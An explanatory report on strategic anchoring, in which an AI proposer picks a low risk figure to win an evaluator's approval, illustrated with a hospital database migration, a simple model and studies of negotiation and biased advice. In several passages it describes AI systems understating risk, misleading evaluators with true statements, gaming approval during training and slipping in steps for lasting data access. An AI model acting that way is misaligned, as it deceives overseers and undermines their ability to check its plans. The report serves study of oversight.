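# Strategic anchoring by a proposer seeking an evaluator's approval

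## What is strategic anchoring, and why might an AI proposer use it?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to fall close to a number they have just seen. In strategic anchoring, someone who wants a particular judgment chooses that number to influence it. Sellers do this with asking prices, and prosecutors do it with the sentences they demand. An AI system that proposes a plan and needs another party's approval has the same opportunity.

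Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to move its appointment records to a new database. The system (the proposer) submits an eight-step plan and states in the first line that the risk of failure is 2 per cent. The hospital approves plans with a risk of 5 per cent or less, so an evaluator must judge whether the true risk is low enough. The evaluator could be a second AI model, but in this example she is a member of staff. If she had worked through the steps without seeing the first line, she would have given each about a 1 per cent chance of going wrong. Assuming the steps fail independently, that makes the total risk nearly 8 per cent, and she would have refused the plan. After seeing the 2 per cent figure, she may instead estimate the total risk at 4 per cent and approve it.

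### How a number pulls a judgment

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) gave the anchoring effect its name and its best-known demonstration. Participants watched a wheel marked from 0 to 100 that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, as *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) notes. They were asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, which served as the anchor, and then asked to estimate the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among people who saw 65, even though the number appeared random and had nothing to do with Africa. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect, though later evidence on incentives is mixed.

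A random number from a wheel is probably a relatively weak anchor. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, but reduced or even absent effects when the anchor was a random number. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, likewise found that anchors have less effect when they carry less information about the answer. These findings offer the hospital little reassurance, because the 2 per cent figure comes from the plan's author and concerns the very quantity the evaluator has to judge.

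Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the idea as a loop in which people test whether the current value is plausible, shift it if it is not, and repeat until a value passes. The hospital's evaluator starts at 2, finds that too low for eight steps, tries 3, then 4, and 4 seems possible. Anything up to 12 might have seemed possible too, but she stopped at the end of the range nearest the anchor.

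If the evaluator stops adjusting at the first plausible value, vagueness should strengthen anchoring, because the near edge of a wide plausible range is far from its middle. The 11 preregistered experiments in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* fit this prediction, as anchors had more influence when a wider range of values seemed plausible. More time and attention should weaken the effect, since the evaluator could then keep adjusting. But this account doesn't explain why plausible anchors also influence estimates, since an evaluator who finds 2 per cent plausible from the start has no reason to begin adjusting.

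Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, press that objection and defend a different account, selective accessibility. On their view, a person comparing a quantity with an anchor tests the hypothesis that the two are equal, and searches memory for facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind most easily when the person makes their own estimate. In one experiment, participants judged whether the average German car cost more or less than an anchor, which was 40,000 marks for some and 20,000 for others. Those given the high figure were then quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and those given the low figure were quicker with words such as "VW".

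This explanation is the more worrying one for someone reading a plan. After seeing a stated risk of 2 per cent, the evaluator would focus on the backups and the rehearsal on test data, and think less about the one step that nobody can undo. Reading more carefully may not protect her, because it gives her more material that fits the figure. Mussweiler and colleagues cite work in which people with more information about the target showed more anchoring. By the end she would have reasons for her 4 per cent estimate and would believe she had reached them independently.

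Neither account has done well in recent tests. Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies, with 898 participants, to test the adjustment account's prediction that people with less time stay closer to the anchor. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint of half or twice the true length. The high hints raised estimates by about 1,570 kilometres on average, and a time limit made no significant difference. The limit halved the time people took, but they did not report feeling more hurried, which somewhat weakens the test. The other three studies found no effect of time either. Röseler and colleagues also consider selective accessibility already falsified by earlier replications. Yet in two preregistered experiments in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues found that selective accessibility did explain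 how an opening offer shapes the counteroffer. They also report that ambitious opening offers have a large effect on final deals. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found stronger anchoring in people under mental load, which fits the adjustment account better.

The evidence for the anchoring effect is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. This matters because a safeguard such as giving the evaluator more time follows from one of the explanations, not from the effect itself.

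### When leaning on the figure is reasonable

A third explanation, given in *Anchoring Revisited*, is that people expect a speaker to be cooperative, so they assume that a figure somebody offers them is near the right answer. This can't explain all anchoring, since people also anchor on numbers from a spun wheel, but it fits the hospital's situation fairly well. The proposer wrote the plan, may have rehearsed it, and may know the old database far better than anyone on the staff. If its risk figures have been right on average, an evaluator who ignored them would make worse decisions.

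An evaluator can rely too much on a proposer's figure even when it is informative. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports an online experiment in which the anchors were hints containing relevant information, and concludes that people let this information influence them too much. It also acknowledges that the bias is harder to prove when an anchor is informative, because people then have a rational reason to follow it. An evaluator therefore cannot clearly separate learning from the proposer's figure from being anchored by it.

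How the proposer arrived at the figure does matter, because trust in a number is reasonable to the extent that the number depends on the facts. If the proposer chose it to win approval, it depends on the evaluator's reactions instead, and an evaluator who still gives it the same weight can be manipulated. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) derives a version of this formally for people exchanging opinions in a network. When a receiver takes messages at face value, a sender who wants to persuade does best by exaggerating, and if the range of messages is limited, the best message can be the most extreme one allowed.

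A strategic anchor is an anchor that the proposer chooses for its effect on the evaluator and not for its accuracy. The definition depends on the proposer's reason for choosing the anchor, which the evaluator usually cannot see, so it helps to compare strategic anchors with things that look similar.

An honest estimate can be as wrong as a strategic one. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents how likely they were to succeed at their tasks, and some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted 77 per cent. A figure like that would anchor an evaluator as surely as one chosen for its effect. If an honest proposer is always too hopeful by about the same amount, the hospital can use a record of its past plans to correct for it, but a proposer that picks figures for their effect can respond to the correction by going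 lower.

A strategic anchor doesn't have to be false. A proposer's analysis might give anything from 2 to 15 per cent, depending on the assumptions, and its plan might lead with the 2 and leave the rest to an appendix. Or the plan might open by saying, truthfully, that each step has a 1 per cent chance of failing. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people anchor on the small chance that any one component fails, and so underestimate the chance that a system with many components does. A fact-checker would pass both versions of the plan. There is some evidence that training pushes models towards misleading people in this way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training a model on human feedback made several kinds of evasive language more common, including paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

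Strategic anchoring is harder to distinguish from ordinary argument. The evaluator can check an argument, such as that the hospital keeps nightly backups, so a failed step would lose at most a day of bookings. This remains an equally good reason even if she later learns that the proposer included it only to win her over. But once she learns that the proposer picked the 2 for its effect, she can infer almost nothing about the risk from it, though it may still influence her judgment. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments in which warning people about the distortion, and even about its direction, did not reduce it, although the newer pooled evidence suggests that some debiasing methods do help.

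Researchers who audit persuasion do not always draw this line. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) sort language models' strategies into 31 acceptable ones and 11 misaligned ones, such as false information and threats. They list "anchoring" as acceptable, along with logical appeal, and its use is associated with larger shifts in the listener's belief. Calling anchoring acceptable is defensible when the figure is honest, but an auditor relying on this list would have no reason to object to the hospital's plan.

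### Separating the proposer from the evaluator

One natural response is to never let the system that proposes a plan approve it. Eric Drexler's open agency model is a general picture of safe AI built around this kind of division. He contrasts it with the usual picture of a single powerful agent that forms goals, plans in private and acts. In an open agency, generative models produce a variety of proposals on request, "diverse, independent" mechanisms compare and evaluate them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps under monitoring. Drexler has in mind large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where human organisations already separate planning, decision and audit. The parts of the system exchange plans in a form that others can read, and he remarks that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection.

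Drexler stresses that the model describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, so much depends on whether the evaluator is actually independent. The hospital has a separate evaluator with full power to refuse. But if she reached her 4 per cent mostly by adding a little to the proposer's 2 per cent, the proposer has in effect taken part in the evaluation, even though the two roles still look separate on the organisation chart. As Drexler's remark about explanations suggests, a well-explained plan is easier to check, but it can also anchor the evaluator more effectively, because the explanation comes with a figure and reasons to believe it.

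Giving an AI evaluator a separate role does not guarantee that it will judge independently. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges inspected an identical database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false verdict from a supposed expert who had screened the work beforehand. That judge scored the migration 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. The example shows a judge setting aside its own inspection in favour of somebody else's conclusion, although the false verdict came from a third party and pushed towards rejection, not from a proposer seeking approval. Earlier verdicts can also reach a judge unintentionally. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes how a previous score can stay in the text that a model reads when it judges again.

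### Where the incentive comes from

An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour serves aims other than the ones its developers and users intended. A misaligned proposer could use a strategic anchor to get approval for a plan that serves those other aims. For example, the migration might also give it lasting access to patient records, which it could use for some other purpose. It needs only one approval to get that access, and a low estimate of the risk is easy to write and hard to prove dishonest.

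A proposer may also learn to use anchors without any hidden purpose. If training rewards a proposer whenever the evaluator approves, it reinforces whatever raises approval, which may include a well-placed figure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with only a weaker model's approval as the reward. During training, approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, and the judge became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a similar problem with human evaluators, in which models learned from ordinary feedback training to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. These experiments concern approval in general, and separate evidence is needed to show whether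 models learn to use anchors in particular.

In the definition above, "chooses" need not imply a plan to mislead. When Wei and colleagues rewarded models for shifting a juror's belief, the models' fabrications per case more than quadrupled, but some of this was not deceit, because the models often failed to recognise that they had made things up. Training could similarly select for opening with low figures without producing anything in the proposer that resembles a plan to mislead. The effect on the evaluator would be the same, and searching the proposer for bad intentions might turn up nothing.

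Rewarding the proposer for how its plans turn out should weaken the incentive, but slowly. Migrations with true risks of 2 per cent and 8 per cent both succeed more than nine times in ten, and the hospital would see the plan with the understated risk fail only about once in thirteen attempts.

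## How much can a proposer gain by choosing what the evaluator sees first?

A low opening figure changes the outcome only for plans the evaluator would otherwise have narrowly refused. Safer plans would have passed anyway, and a very dangerous plan would need a figure too low for the evaluator to believe. A small model illustrates how wide this range is. The model and its numbers were invented for this report, with the numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

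### A model with one figure

Let s be the risk the evaluator would estimate if she read the plan without the proposer's figure, and let a be the figure the proposer states. Her final estimate is a mixture of the two:

final estimate = (1 − w)s + wa

The anchoring weight w is the share of the evaluator's estimate that comes from the proposer's figure. At 0 she ignores the figure, and at 1 she adopts it. She approves the plan if her final estimate is no higher than the approval threshold, t. She also has a credibility limit, c. If the stated figure is more than c points below s, she disbelieves it and relies on s alone. An anchored evaluator never works out s exactly, but she can still recognise some figures as absurd without calculation, such as a stated risk of 0.01 per cent for an eight-step migration.

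To get a plan with s above t approved, the proposer has to understate the risk by at least (s − t)/w, which follows from setting the final estimate equal to t. To be believed, it can understate the risk by at most c. It can do both only if (s − t)/w is no more than c, so the riskiest plan that can pass has

s = t + wc

Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, the credibility limit is 6 points and w is 0.4. The evaluator would put a certain plan at 12 per cent and refuse it. If the proposer states 7 per cent, her estimate becomes 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10, and she approves. With a lower weight, the same plan fails:

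| Anchoring weight (w) | Figure needed to pass a 12% plan | Lowest figure she believes for that plan | Riskiest plan that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% | 6% | 12.4% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 6% | 11.2% |
| 0 | none works | 6% | 10% |

Experimenters have measured the anchor's pull in people and in language models. The weight of 0.4 used here is only a round number. The hospital example implies a larger weight, about two thirds, because the evaluator's estimate falls from nearly 8 per cent to 4 per cent after it sees a figure of 2 per cent.

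A gain of 2.4 points is modest, and no opening figure in this model would get a 40 per cent plan approved. The harm depends on how many plans fall between 10 and 12.4 per cent, and a proposer that also designs the plans can change that number. A misaligned proposer could take a migration with a 9 per cent risk, add a step that serves its own purposes and raises the risk by 3 points, and still get approval.

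The hospital could respond by lowering its threshold to 7.6 per cent, which brings the limit back to 10. But an honest proposer with a 9 per cent plan would then be refused, while a dishonest one would still get the same plan approved.

### What discounting removes

A rational evaluator who knows that this proposer's figures run d points too low would add d before giving the figure any weight. The limit then falls to t + w(c − d), so the proposer gains only from the understatement she fails to correct. With a correction of 4 points the limit is 10.8 per cent, and with a correction of 6 points the proposer gains nothing, even though w is still 0.4.

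A receiver can easily undo the shading when it is regular. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, showed eight language models a number between 0 and 1 and told them they would score best if a receiver acted on a slightly higher one. Excluding one model that often broke the required format, the models generally announced the true number plus their own bias. A receiver who has learned this pattern can subtract the bias to recover the true number. But the receiver in this study learned it from messages matched with true values, whereas the hospital sees only which migrations failed.

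Discounting is harder if the proposer answers each correction with a lower figure. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what communication can survive between a biased, better-informed sender and a receiver who understands the bias. Their answer is that the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. In the standard textbook case, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues used as their benchmark, every true value is equally likely and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. The largest possible number of intervals is then

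−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up

where b is the sender's bias as a share of the whole range.

Suppose a risk could lie anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, and the proposer wants the evaluator's estimate to be 2.4 points below the truth. Here b is 0.12 and the formula allows two intervals, "low" (0 to 14.8 per cent) and "high" (14.8 to 20). The evaluator estimates the middle of whichever interval she hears, which is 7.4 for "low" and 17.4 for "high". A proposer whose plan has a risk of exactly 14.8 per cent would like her to believe 12.4, which is 5 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the messages. Below that border it prefers to say "low", and above it "high", which is why she can believe the message. If the bias were 5 points or more, only one interval would remain and she would learn nothing from the message. Game theorists call this "babbling", and *Communication Enhances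 LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) uses the term for the uninformative messages that theory predicts when incentives diverge.

Even with two intervals, discounting makes the evaluator's estimates right on average but not for every plan. With a threshold of 10 per cent, she would approve a plan after hearing "low", although some plans described that way have a risk of nearly 15 per cent.

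A proposer that wants approval whatever the risk can convey less, because it would say "low" about every plan. If the proposer can freely make up its figure and the evaluator can't check it, a rational evaluator should ignore it and rely on her own reading, which is the w = 0 row of the table. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this theory, in which messages can't be verified, with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A log of the rehearsal that the proposer could not edit would bring the hospital closer to the second case by giving the evaluator a way to check the figure.

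Real evaluators may not be this suspicious. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, analysed a sender whose receiver might simply believe the message. The sender exaggerates and the receiver's action is biased, but the messages carry more precise information than they would if every receiver were fully strategic. On this account, a strategic anchor benefits the proposer because some evaluators don't correct for it, even if the proposer doesn't know which ones.

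Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) concluded in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people generally do not discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation reports an experiment in which 147 students either estimated the value of jars of coins or advised those who did. Advisers could examine a jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. When both earned more for accuracy, the average advice was $16.48. When advisers earned more for high estimates and estimators read a note disclosing this, the average advice was $24.16. Estimators discounted the advice by about $4 more in the second case, but the advice was almost $8 higher. Their average estimate therefore rose from $14.21 to $18.14, about half as much as the advice did.

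Cain acknowledges that students in the jar experiment tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. When the conflict of interest was disclosed, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were still further off than when the conflict was hidden. In a separate quiz with 112 students, Cain and Moore warned some participants that the suggested answers came from someone trying to push their answers too high or too low. The warnings made no significant difference to the answers.

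*Under the Influence* (2026), however, cites recent work suggesting that people weigh advice much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would, by considering what the adviser wants. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that laboratory results on disclosure are mixed, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The hospital lacks that clarity because a 2 per cent figure might be honest. The evaluator can also know that the proposer wants approval without knowing how much to add to the figure.

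Too large a discount can also make the evaluator refuse an honest plan. A discount of 4 points, for example, moves an honest 9 per cent plan to 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 10.6 per cent, which the evaluator refuses. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) reports something similar from experiments. Disclosing an adviser's conflicting interests may hurt laypeople in most situations, where the advice is not biased.

### Choosing the options instead of the figure

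A proposer that controls the evaluator's options can also gain a great deal, even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. This is agenda control, and it should be distinguished from anchoring because the remedies differ. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses it in local referendums on public spending. An official called the setter proposes a budget, and voters can only accept it or get a fallback that the law has fixed in advance.

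Suppose the hospital's evaluator thinks the right yearly budget for the records system is £50,000, and the budget will stay at £20,000 if she refuses the proposal. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, she will accept anything up to £80,000, because that is no further from her ideal than £20,000 is. A proposer that wants as much money as possible asks for £80,000 and gets it. Hiding the proposer's figures from her while she formed her estimate would not change this outcome, because her estimate was £50,000 throughout. The outcome would change if she could also choose a £50,000 plan.

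The worse the fallback, the more the setter can extract. If a refusal left the hospital with no budget at all, the same evaluator would accept £100,000. In Oregon, a school district's fallback budget grew by a fixed percentage from a base related to its spending in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a small base would end up spending more, because their voters faced a worse outcome if they said no, but they had not yet tested this. They also suggested that making public agencies justify their budgets from zero could strengthen the agencies, at least where nobody would really let a programme lapse. Requiring approval for everything an AI system does could strengthen the system in the same way if refusing would seriously harm the hospital.

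Anchoring and agenda control can add to each other. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) extends the setter model to an evaluator who is unsure of her own ideal. If the fallback is zero and her losses grow with the square of the distance from her ideal, she accepts anything up to twice the ideal she expects. The evaluator in the paper updates correctly on real evidence, but the doubling would also apply if an anchor had shifted her expected ideal. With a fallback of £20,000, if the proposer says the right budget is £56,000 and she gives that figure a weight of 0.4, her expected ideal rises from £50,000 to £52,400, and the most she will accept rises from £80,000 to £84,800.

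A rational evaluator can infer something from the choice of plan as well as from the figure attached to it. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), a proposer picks one policy from a private set, and the evaluator knows this but can judge the policy's merits only some of the time. In one example, the set has eight policies and she can judge one proposal in four. About 84 per cent of proposals would benefit both sides, but only 34 per cent pass, because she usually refuses a proposal she cannot judge. The proposer would do better if the policy were picked at random. So an evaluator who knows about strategic selection and cannot check the plan may avoid manipulation mainly by turning down good plans, which is bad for the hospital and for an honest proposer.

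### Where the model is too simple

The formula t + wc treats the pull as linear, with every figure getting the same weight until the evaluator suddenly stops believing it. Real disbelief is probably more gradual. Cain raises the possibility that advisers hold back for fear that people will dismiss extreme advice, but did not measure where dismissal begins, so c is less certain than w. The two may also rise together, because vagueness both strengthens anchoring and leaves more low figures believable. A vague plan could therefore increase the proposer's gain through both w and c.

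Plans usually contain more than one figure. Suppose the proposer gives a separate risk for each of the eight steps, and the evaluator will believe a figure up to 1 point below her own for any one step. When the risks are small, the plan's total risk is roughly their sum, so the understatements could total 8 points, more than the 6 she would accept in a single figure for the whole plan. With w at 0.4, the limit rises from 12.4 to about 13.2 per cent.

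The model also assumes that the proposer knows the threshold and how the evaluator will react. For the 12 per cent plan, only figures between 6 and 7 per cent work. If her credibility limit were 4 points instead of 6, no figure would work. Uncertainty of this kind can weaken agenda control too. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a proposer that does not know which proposals would fail may do best to offer a menu, and the evaluator then often gets exactly what she wants. But a proposer that can try again learns from each refusal, and *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) considers how a setter might exploit a sequence of elections. If the hospital lets the system resubmit a rejected plan with a new first line, the system can search for the figure that works.

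## How much does an opening offer move a negotiated outcome?

A seller who asks $36 million for a factory wants the buyer to pay more, and the buyer knows it. Studies of such opening offers, usually called first offers, give some idea of how strongly a figure can influence the outcome when the motive behind it is obvious, and how extreme it can be before the other side walks away. These correspond roughly to the anchoring weight (w) and the credibility limit (c) in the model above.

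The largest synthesis, a meta-analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues, pools 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They counted only offers that one negotiator made to another, leaving out random numbers and third-party valuations.

### What an opening offer gains

Negotiators who made the first offer did better than those who waited (g = 0.42). The statistic g is the difference between two groups' average results, divided by the typical spread of results within a group. If sale prices typically vary by about $1,000 around their average, a g of 0.42 means that moving first is worth about $420. Petrowsky and colleagues translate this as 60 in 100 negotiators benefiting from moving first.

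People who made larger opening offers also tended to get better final results. The correlation (r) was 0.62, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring r shows that opening offers statistically account for 38 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The offers may not have caused that variation, because a confident negotiator may both open high and hold out longer.

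Experiments in which the researchers choose the opening offer avoid that problem. In these, ambitious offers produced better results for the offerer than moderate ones, with g = 1.14. This is a large effect, but its size depends partly on how far apart the researchers set the two offers. Each extra percentage point between them adds about 0.045 to g, so an experiment comparing $1,100 with $1,000 should find a g of about 0.45. One scenario study compared openings of $350,200 and $150,200 and found a g of 17. The 1.14 can't be used as an anchoring weight, which is the number of dollars the outcome moves for each dollar in the offer.

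The comparison between ambitious and moderate offers still matters most for an AI proposer. The proposer already moves first because it writes the plan, but it can choose how low to state the risk.

### Correcting for unpublished studies

Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, which inflates the average published effect. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven methods for detecting or correcting this bias. The table includes two that they emphasise: a selection model, which accounts for significant results being more likely to be published, and a Bayesian method that averages over 36 models of the bias. The table lists the correlation of 0.62 as its equivalent, g = 1.56.

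| Effect | Average g | Selection model | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 0.42 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Larger offers and better outcomes | 1.56 | no bias found | 0.82 |
| Ambitious against moderate offers | 1.14 | no bias found | 0.56 |
| Ambitious offers and number of deals | −0.42 | no bias found | no bias found |
| Ambitious offers and recipient's feelings | −0.40 | no bias found | no bias found |

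The benefit of moving first almost disappears. The benefit of ambition halves under the Bayesian method, and its interval then runs from just below zero to 1.19. The correlation holds up best, but it is the weakest evidence about causes, and its corrected value of 0.82 is equivalent to an r of about 0.37, which accounts for only 14 per cent of the variation.

The loss of the first-mover benefit matters less for an AI proposer than for an evaluator deciding whether to name a figure first. First movers in these studies include people who opened too timidly and so anchored the other side in the wrong direction.

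Even before any correction, the effects vary a great deal between studies. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of the true effects of moving first lie between −0.32 and 1.16, so moving first backfires in some settings. Only 6 of the 90 studies were preregistered, and 366 of the 374 effects come from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, where participants don't own what they are negotiating over.

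### What an extreme offer costs

Ambitious offers led more negotiations to end without a deal (g = −0.42). They also made recipients feel worse about the outcome, the process and the other person (g = −0.40). Correcting for publication bias barely changes either estimate.

An opening that causes most negotiations to fail can still look very effective, because studies of final prices leave out the failed ones. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, openings of £280 and £140 produced a difference of g = 5.38 in agreed prices. But the higher opening also produced many more impasses (g = −1.09), and the price comparison covers only 35 participants, compared with 160 for impasses.

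The impasse estimate is much less secure than the price estimates. It comes from 13 effects in seven studies of single-issue negotiations. Five of those effects are from one paper whose offers differed by less than 8 per cent, and all five are close to zero, so the average may understate how much an extreme offer raises the risk of impasse. The Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports that Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School suspects something similar, because participants in studies may be keener to agree than negotiators in the real world.

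An impasse over an extreme opening price doesn't necessarily show that anchors have a credibility limit. The buyer may have walked away because they didn't believe the price, much as an evaluator might not believe an absurd risk figure, but they may instead have been unable to afford it or felt insulted by it.

### Four prices for a factory

Petrowsky and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments that help separate these reasons. In one, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and were told to pay no more than $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the other, 1,069 people negotiated several issues at once in a deal over a café, again with four similarly spaced openings. Before making a counteroffer, participants said how likely they thought an impasse was and how they felt about the relationship. The seller was a script that rejected anything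 below its opening price and asked for more, until the buyer gave in or had made four counteroffers.

Higher openings raised both counteroffers and the expected risk of impasse in both experiments, and they harmed the relationship. In the factory sale, the opening price accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in buyers' first counteroffers and 32 per cent in their last. The first counteroffer is the better measure of anchoring because, by the last one, buyers were also responding to a seller who had refused to concede. An evaluator reviewing a plan doesn't face that pressure unless the proposer can keep resubmitting it.

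To find out why the openings worked, the researchers asked participants afterwards about eight possible mechanisms. They compared how well these predicted a low expected chance of a deal, leaving out the two anchoring accounts, which they did not expect to affect it. Anger was the best predictor in both sales. The next best was finding the seller unpleasant in the café sale, and a sense that the seller could have claimed more with a bolder opening in the factory sale. Anger accounted for 42 per cent of the variation that the remaining mechanisms explained in the factory sale and 52 per cent in the café sale. Buyers' awareness of their financial limits accounted for less than 1 per cent in each, even though three of the four factory prices exceeded the limit in their instructions. This suggests that people expect talks to fail mainly because an extreme price angers them.

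A higher opening made the seller seem more powerful, and buyers who saw the seller as powerful made higher counteroffers. This affected counteroffers a good deal in the factory sale and much less in the café sale.

The abstract also credits selective accessibility, the account in which an anchor brings supporting facts to mind, but the detailed results only partly fit it. Buyers who thought more about the plant's merits did offer more, but higher openings made buyers think about those merits less. The results don't support the adjustment account either, because buyers who heard higher prices were more likely to feel that they had moved far enough away from them. Neither process, as measured here, can explain why a higher opening raised counteroffers. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that anger may have kept buyers from thinking about the plant's merits, and that buyers who had moved a long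 way in dollars felt they had done enough. People may be unable to report these processes in a questionnaire, though that would normally produce no effect rather than a reversed one.

### Offers on eBay

Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues analysed more than 26 million eBay negotiations in *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (2023). Sellers had listed items at a fixed price and invited offers. Lower offers from buyers were linearly associated with lower final prices, while the risk of impasse followed a curve. According to ESMT Berlin (2023), Schweinsberg's institution, offers between 90 and 100 per cent of the asking price fall in a "safety zone". The risk then climbs steadily as offers fall to 20 per cent of the asking price, and levels off below that.

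This supports the suspicion that disbelief is gradual and that a sharp credibility limit is a simplification. But refusal is only loosely comparable to disbelief, because a seller who refuses $30 for a $100 lamp may not doubt the buyer's honesty and may simply want more money.

*Optimizing Counteroffers* (Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of the pull from the same data. Among the 11.8 million negotiations that ended in a sale, an offer lower by 10 per cent of the list price was associated with a final price lower by about 8 per cent of the list price. The true value of w is almost certainly lower than the 0.8 this suggests, because sellers often accept the first offer outright, and the final price then equals the offer whatever the seller thinks the item is worth. In the field experiment in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*,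 sellers immediately accepted 1,550 of the researchers' 3,586 eBay offers. The price data also exclude sellers who refused a low offer and never reached a deal, and buyers may offer less for goods that are overpriced to begin with.

Teichmann and colleagues therefore added an experiment. They asked 213 people to imagine selling a bicycle listed at $160, and showed them a buyer's offer of either $120 or $80. Sellers who saw $120 expected to settle at about $136 on average, and those who saw $80 expected about $116. The $40 difference in offers moved the expected price by $19, or nearly half that difference, and moved the sellers' next asking price by about $10.50, or roughly a quarter of it.

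These ratios are closer to an anchoring weight than anything in the meta-analysis, and the 0.4 in the model lies between them. But they don't measure anchoring alone. A low offer is also evidence that the buyer has little to spend, which gives sellers good reason to expect less. Sellers who saw an $80 offer estimated that the buyer's maximum was $25 lower than sellers who saw a $120 offer did.

The lower offer also raised the expected risk of impasse, from 34 to 59 per cent. Whether it is worth that risk depends on how much the buyer values the bicycle. Based on the sellers' expectations, a buyer who values it at $150 gains more on average by offering $80 (about $14) than $120 (about $9), but one who values it at $180 does slightly better by offering $120 (about $29, compared with $26). The best offer also varies in the eBay data. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* puts it at 80 per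 cent of the list price overall, but anywhere from 33 to 95 per cent depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minds losing the deal.

### From bargaining to approval

An ambitious opening figure probably also influences an evaluator who is deciding whether to approve a proposal. Negotiators know that the other side is asking for more than it needs, but ambitious offers still influence them, just as inflated advice influenced the estimators in Cain's jar experiment.

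The bargaining evidence on the drawbacks of an extreme figure applies less well to a proposer seeking approval. In bargaining the figure is part of the deal, so the recipient must give up more to accept a more ambitious offer. The offerer accepts a lower chance of agreement in return for better terms. A stated risk of 2 per cent requires nothing from the hospital and makes the plan look better, so lowering the figure raises the chance of approval until the evaluator stops believing it. A low figure is also unlikely to make her angry, because it seems like good news, and anger was the main source of expected impasses in the factory and café sales. The proposer could understate a risk further than a seller can overstate a price before meeting resistance. The bargaining evidence applies more directly to a request for money or access, which is closer to an ordinary offer.

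An evaluator also doesn't have to make a counteroffer. Most of the studies measure how far one number moves another, but the hospital's evaluator says yes or no, so none of these results shows how often an opening figure turns a refusal into an approval. An evaluator who can refuse may be in a stronger position than a buyer who has come to buy.

Real plans cover many issues, and first offers have smaller effects when negotiators have more issues to settle. In the meta-analysis, the average effect on outcomes was 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more, so the decline was not steady. Opening offers also had less influence on counteroffers in the café sale than in the factory sale. A headline risk figure might therefore have less influence in a long plan, but this may not hold when the evaluator can only accept or refuse the plan as written. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest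 that people facing complex offers may defend themselves with creative counteroffers, giving way on one issue to gain on another, and such an evaluator cannot make counteroffers.

Almost all the effects in the meta-analysis (357 of 374) come from one-off encounters, whereas a hospital would deal with the same proposer repeatedly. *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All* describes earlier research in which people who had faced an extreme opening offer were less willing to negotiate with the same person again. In a simulated market, negotiators who made extreme opening offers earned less overall, because their negotiations took longer and failed more often. A proposer that needs approval every month therefore has more reason for restraint than one that needs it once. But the people in that research could see at once that an offer was extreme, while the hospital might never learn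 that a risk was understated.

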